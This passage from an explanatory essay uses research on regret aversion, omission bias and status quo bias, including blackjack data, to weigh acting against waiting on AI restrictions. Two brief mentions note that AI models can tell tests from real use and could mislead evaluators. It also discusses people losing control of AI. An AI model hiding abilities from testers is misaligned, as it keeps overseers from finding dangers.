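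A broader review also suggests that regret only partly explains omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77 and some signs of publication bias. The bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions. Anticipated regret cannot explain the bias in those judgments, because people judging a stranger's behaviour have no choice of their own to regret.

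Blame is a more direct explanation for those judgments. In Feldman and Albarracín's second experiment, 77% of people held George more responsible for the bad outcome than Paul. Changing the firm's norms altered how much regret they expected him to feel but not how responsible they thought he was. Fear of blame may also stop people from acting. Kahneman gives the example of a doctor who could try an unusual treatment on a very ill patient. If it fails, the doctor may face regret, blame and a lawsuit. All three are reasons to choose the usual treatment, so we can't tell from the doctor's choice alone which one mattered.

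Regret may depend on whether people can justify their choice. Reb and Connolly, in *Justifiability Perceptions and Anticipated Regret*, found that people expected more regret from unusual behaviour largely because it seemed harder to justify. Feldman and Albarracín's family experiment does not support this, since the family's norms changed expected regret without changing how justified either decision seemed.

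Another difficulty with tracing omission bias to regret is that acting may also increase rejoicing. Kahneman writes that people expect to be happier when they gamble and win than when they get the same amount without gambling. Regret would therefore cause inaction only if acting increased it more than rejoicing, or if people gave it more weight. Kahneman describes the effect of acting as at least as strong for losses as for gains. Studies of good outcomes disagree about whether acting increases rejoicing, and some have found little or no difference between action and inaction.

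### Status quo bias

Status quo bias means preferring an option because it is the existing one. In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people choosing investments tend to keep funds they already hold, even when switching would be more profitable. The bias is easy to confuse with omission bias because keeping what one has usually requires no action. The two conflict when keeping it does require action. When an insurance policy is about to expire, for example, status quo bias favours renewing it and omission bias favours letting it lapse.

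Keeping the status quo is more clearly linked to lower regret than inaction is. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (2023) combined 59 results from 13 papers on five ways of avoiding a decision, including keeping the status quo, not acting, postponing the choice and leaving it to someone else. On average, avoiding a decision reduced regret by 0.23 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Only keeping the status quo reduced it reliably, by 0.45 standard deviations. As with the football coaches, avoiding a decision increased regret when the same choice had turned out badly before.

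This supports Kahneman's emphasis on defaults, but it concerns regret after a decision, so it does not show that people keep the status quo because they foresee less regret. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, could produce the same choices. Suppose the extra pay in a new job is worth 15 units to someone and the longer commute is a loss of 10. If losses are weighted double, the commute counts as a loss of 20, and the person keeps their current job even without thinking about regret.

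Kahneman's examples often involve both regret and loss aversion. People will pay only a limited amount for a vaccine against a quick, painless and fatal disease that they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already caught. They usually demand far more to volunteer for research that exposes them to the same risk. Many parents refuse, at any discount, to switch to an insecticide that raises the risk of harm from 15 to 16 per 10,000 bottles, although the money saved could buy more safety elsewhere. Kahneman attributes such choices partly to the regret people would feel if they had accepted the risk themselves. But accepting the risk also means giving up some existing safety, which loss aversion would discourage anyway.

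Loss aversion explains the experiments on norms less well. In the story about inherited shares, the $200,000 shortfall was the same in both societies, yet changing the social norm more than doubled the regret people expected from keeping the shares. Loss aversion also doesn't explain why choices in the feedback experiments changed when people knew they would learn the rejected option's result. Neither finding rules out loss aversion as a cause of status quo bias, and it may operate together with regret aversion.

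### Overcautious play in Las Vegas

Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations. Carlin and Robinson (2009), in *Fear and loathing in Las Vegas*, instead studied 4,394 hands that people played with their own money at a casino blackjack table. Mistakes in blackjack are easy to identify because a published strategy gives the best move for every hand. Players also bet before they decide whether to take a card, so the stake is fixed for most decisions, and even someone who dislikes risk should make the move most likely to win.

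Players departed from the strategy 423 times. They were too cautious in 339 of these cases (80%), usually because they failed to take a card when they should have. If mistakes had been spread evenly over the situations in the main part of the strategy table, 56% would have been too cautious. An earlier working paper by Carlin and Robinson put this expected share at 53%, using simulated hands. The clearest evidence comes from totals of 13 to 16 without an ace counted as 11, where the only decision is whether to take a card. Of the 122 mistakes on these hands, 105 (86%) were too cautious, compared with an expected 62%.

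| Type of mistake | Number | Amount won | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too cautious | 339 | $2,316 | $5,245 |
| Too aggressive | 84 | $705 | $1,142 |

The cautious mistakes came with a net loss of $2,929, or about $8.60 each, compared with about $5.20 for each aggressive mistake. Players won 37% of the hands they misplayed and 48% of those they played correctly. These figures probably overstate the cost of the mistakes, because people are more likely to misplay difficult hands, such as a total of 15, which often lose even with correct play.

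Carlin and Robinson attribute the caution to anticipated regret. A player who takes a card and goes over 21 loses immediately, even if the dealer later goes over as well, and can easily imagine having stopped. A player who stops too soon loses only if the dealer has the better hand, which may feel less like the player's own doing. In their working paper, Carlin and Robinson also found that mistakes were about 10% more likely to be cautious after aggressive play in the previous round, though the data did not identify individual players.

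Carlin and Robinson tested other explanations for the mistakes. Hands with an ace are harder to play, but they did not produce more mistakes. Players might also stop early to stay in the round for longer. If so, cautious mistakes should be more common among those who act first, since they have the longest wait, but a player's seat made no clear difference. Carlin and Robinson could not rule this motive out, and they argue that it would still count as regret aversion, because the player would be avoiding the regret of missing the rest of the round. But regret defined that broadly is hard to distinguish from enjoyment of the game.

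The casino data therefore show a costly preference for caution more clearly than its cause, because nobody measured what the players felt. The data also don't separate omission from default, as Carlin and Robinson acknowledge. Stopping may have been both the less active choice and the expected one. The simulated game suggests a way to separate the two, in which the dealer asks some players whether they want to stand and others whether they want to hit.

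## Acting or waiting on AI risk

Unlike blackjack players, who can look up the best move for every hand, governments and AI laboratories have no guide for deciding whether to restrict AI development. Early restrictions may prove needless and costly, while waiting for evidence may mean acting too late.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but researchers need time to find out how they affect society. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work or even cause harm, but if they wait, they leave society exposed. The previous edition (2025) warns that a sudden leap in capabilities could make the danger impossible to reduce. One such danger is that people lose control of AI systems and have no clear way to regain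 it. Waiting may also bring less evidence than policymakers hope, because AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities.

Acting on AI risk or waiting could each lead to regret, but no published study appears to measure anticipated regret about AI policy. Surveys cover related attitudes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures how risky and unpredictable people think AI is and whether they think it needs regulation, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing or banning advanced AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) relates Americans' concerns about AI to whether they favour precaution or unrestricted innovation.

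*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer because it compares acting now with waiting, though only for AI systems that might have experiences of their own. On a scale centred on zero, the public's average support was 0.81 for regulating such systems now and 0.01 for regulating them once they exist or soon will. AI researchers were close to neutral on both. Fear of regretting a delay may explain the public's answers, but so would the fact that the public leaned towards discouraging such systems altogether. The discussion of regret and AI below therefore relies on findings about gambles, investments and vaccination, which may not carry over to AI.

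### Arguments for acting and for waiting

Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. Grace also thinks that people could easily correct a mistaken stop, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it and can start again.

Waiting may be harder to reverse than acting. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, makes this case in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless development slows. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.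 Otherwise China could steal the most advanced system, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

Laws also take time to come into force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals before the US Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would allow emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress spent a year gathering evidence before passing it, most of those measures would be two and a half years away.

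On the other side, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, doubts that a pause would be temporary. Wolajacy argues that heavy investment drives the current pace of AI and that a pause would scare investors away, leaving only the slower improvement of computer chips to drive progress. People might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk to humanity's survival. This argument comes closest of these to an appeal to future regret. It opens with the sadness of "a revolution that failed to happen", which resembles the wistful regret over inaction that Gilovich and Medvec studied.

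Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, objects to a pause by the leading companies alone. He argues that they can take burdensome safety measures only while they are ahead, so if they paused, rivals would catch up and companies would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker states that his views are independent.

Grace and wolajacy disagree about how much would be lost if a restriction proved mistaken, and Decker doubts that a pause by a few companies would prevent much harm, so none of these disagreements is mainly about regret.

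### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that restricting AI yields 80 more units of utility than waiting if the danger is real, and 10 fewer if it is not. Under expected utility theory, restricting is the better choice when 80 times the probability of danger exceeds 10 times the probability of no danger, which is when the probability of danger is above 10/90, or about 11.1%.

The table compares this threshold with the ones from regret theory, again using Q(x) = x^1.5. In the last two rows, regret about departing from the default has triple weight.

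| Rule | Weight of waiting wrongly | Weight of restricting wrongly | Restrict above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 80 | 10 | 11.1% |
| Regret theory | 716 | 31.6 | 4.2% |
| Regret theory, restricting departs from the default | 716 | 94.9 | 11.7% |
| Regret theory, waiting departs from the default | 2,147 | 31.6 | 1.5% |

The triple weight is an addition to the 1982 theory, in which only the gap between the outcomes matters. It shows how much could depend on the default. The convex Q makes waiting wrongly count 2.8 times as much relative to restricting wrongly. When restricting is the departure from the default, the triple weight divides this by three. The two effects then nearly cancel and the threshold is almost the same as under expected utility, so an official swayed by both could look like someone who feels no regret.

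A weight of three is probably too high. In Feldman and Albarracín's story about inherited shares, people expected 2.4 times as much regret from switching as from keeping the shares when society valued inaction. When society valued action, they expected 1.2 times as much regret from keeping the shares as from switching. With these ratios as weights, the last two thresholds become 9.6% and 3.6%. These figures are rough, since a rating of 4 need not mean twice as much regret as a rating of 2.

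The convex Q is uncertain, because its exponent of 1.5 comes from students' choices between modest sums of money, and later experiments mostly failed to find the choices it predicts. Also, the costs in the example fall on society, but whoever makes the decision feels the regret.

Whether regret changes the choice depends on how likely the danger seems. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10–20% chance that AI will speed up its own development enormously within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. If half of such cases ended in disaster (another invented figure), the probability of danger would be 5–10% on Erdil's estimate and above 25% on Kokotajlo's. On Kokotajlo's estimate, every rule in the table would favour restricting. On Erdil's, expected utility would favour waiting and regret theory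 would favour restricting, unless the default added enough weight against restricting. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but that does not show what part regret plays in his view.

Regret aversion does not always favour restriction. If wolajacy is right that a stop could be permanent, the loss from a needless restriction might also be 80. The threshold would then be 50%, with or without a convex Q. If the loss were 320, the threshold would be 80% under expected utility and 89% under regret theory. A convex Q gives extra weight to whichever mistake would be worse, so equally regret-averse people can draw opposite conclusions if they disagree about the losses.

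The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this argument and reports that Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise policymakers not to act on speculative estimates. But rejecting the probabilities does not by itself favour waiting. Minimax regret uses no probabilities, and with the costs in the example it favours restricting AI however unlikely the danger is, because the largest possible shortfall is 10 for restricting and 80 for waiting. A case for waiting needs a further premise, such as that restriction would cost much more than in the example, or that those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof.

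### What counts as the default

For a government without AI laws, passing one is both an action and a departure from the default. The omission account and Kahneman's default account therefore both predict that officials will expect more regret from a needless law than from an equally harmful failure to pass one. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, treats existing law as the default when he writes that "we should only depart from the existing regulatory regime" once the additional risks of AI are understood. His position need not reflect anticipated regret, since he may simply believe that new rules require strong evidence.

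Casper and colleagues object that such a standard can keep the evidence from appearing, because companies have little reason to publish findings that would count against them. They favour rules that make companies produce and share information about risks. These rules still depart from the default, but they let development continue, so a government might regret them less if the danger turned out not to be real.

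The two accounts can lead to different predictions about an AI laboratory. Releasing a model and training a larger one, which takes a great deal of money and work, are both actions. But a laboratory exists to develop AI, so its staff, investors and rivals expect it to continue. If people regret actions more, its leaders should fear harm from a model they released more than the losses from holding it back. If people regret departures from the default more, its leaders should fear a needless pause more.

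In experiments, norms that favoured action weakened the action effect but did not clearly reverse it. A laboratory's culture of rapid development may therefore remove a bias towards holding back without creating an equally strong bias towards carrying on.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Continuing development is therefore the default. Lifland (2026) quotes this statement in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and proposes the opposite default, which is to pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the negotiations fail.

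A laboratory that wants its rivals to pause too faces a similar choice. It could promise to pause if they do, or pause first and resume if they do not follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pausing first. Keeping the promise would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which Irving doubts companies tend to do. When the evidence is unclear, a laboratory that has only promised to pause keeps developing, while one that has already paused may stay paused.

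Legislation can also change the default. The MONITOR Act, another of the three proposals, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased, so approving it would be both an action and a departure from the default. Hashim and colleagues note that the Trump administration already takes much the same approach in practice, so the default for US releases may have started to change before any law has passed.

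A serious, visible AI accident could make officials more inclined to act, because they might expect more regret from doing nothing and seeing a second accident than from imposing restrictions that proved unnecessary. Doing nothing would resemble the football coach's decision to keep the same team after a heavy defeat. Nobody has tested this effect for AI.

### Outcomes that nobody sees or survives

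If a government restricts AI and no disaster follows, it may never learn whether the restriction was needed. The outcome can look the same whether the restriction prevented a disaster or there was never any danger.

Waiting gives clearer feedback only if it ends badly. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped engineers disregard safety warnings. Years without an AI disaster could likewise mean either that there is no danger or that the disaster has not happened yet.

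The feedback experiments suggest that people lean towards an option when they won't find out whether choosing it was a mistake. A decision-maker who will never learn that a restriction on AI was needless therefore has less regret to fear from imposing it. The possibility of extinction reduces the fear of regret from waiting instead, because nobody would be left to regret having waited too long.

The worked example shows how much these two complications could change the choice. Suppose the extra weight from Q is all regret, with no rejoicing, and people feel no regret if they never learn of a mistake or don't survive it. The loss from restricting needlessly is then 10, plus 21.6 if the decision-maker feels regret. The loss from waiting too long is 80, plus 636 if anyone survives to feel regret.

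| Mistakes that cause regret | Restrict above |
|---|---|
| Both | 4.2% |
| Only waiting too long | 1.4% |
| Only restricting needlessly | 28.3% |
| Neither | 11.1% |

If a needless restriction would never be discovered but survivors would regret a disaster, the threshold falls to 1.4%. If the disaster would kill everyone and a needless restriction would be obvious, it rises to 28.3%. If neither mistake would cause regret, the threshold is the same as under expected utility.

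In practice, a needless restriction may still cause regret. Companies and patients who lose out on new products will notice the loss, and critics can blame officials for it without proving that the danger was unreal. Enforcement may have visible drawbacks too. Max Hodak, co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, warned in a panel discussion that a ban on large training runs would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Some restrictions would also produce evidence of whether they were needed. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, who might find a dangerous ability in a model before its release, although a model that recognises the test could mislead them.

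The figure for extinction is harder to accept. The example keeps the loss at 80 whether or not anyone survives, yet the probability of disaster needed to justify restriction is almost seven times as high if there are no survivors. This is because Loomes and Sugden defend counting regret as one of the consequences of a choice, and regret that nobody will feel is not a consequence. The deaths still count as part of the ordinary loss, which would be far larger for extinction than for a disaster with survivors.

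People may not reason this way when they decide. Someone can imagine the last days before a catastrophe and dread having allowed it, even if the regret would be brief. The experiments cannot show whether such a thought affects choices as ordinary anticipated regret does, because their participants expected to be alive to learn the result. People could also survive some of the disasters in this debate, such as a loss of control over AI, and have many years to regret having waited.
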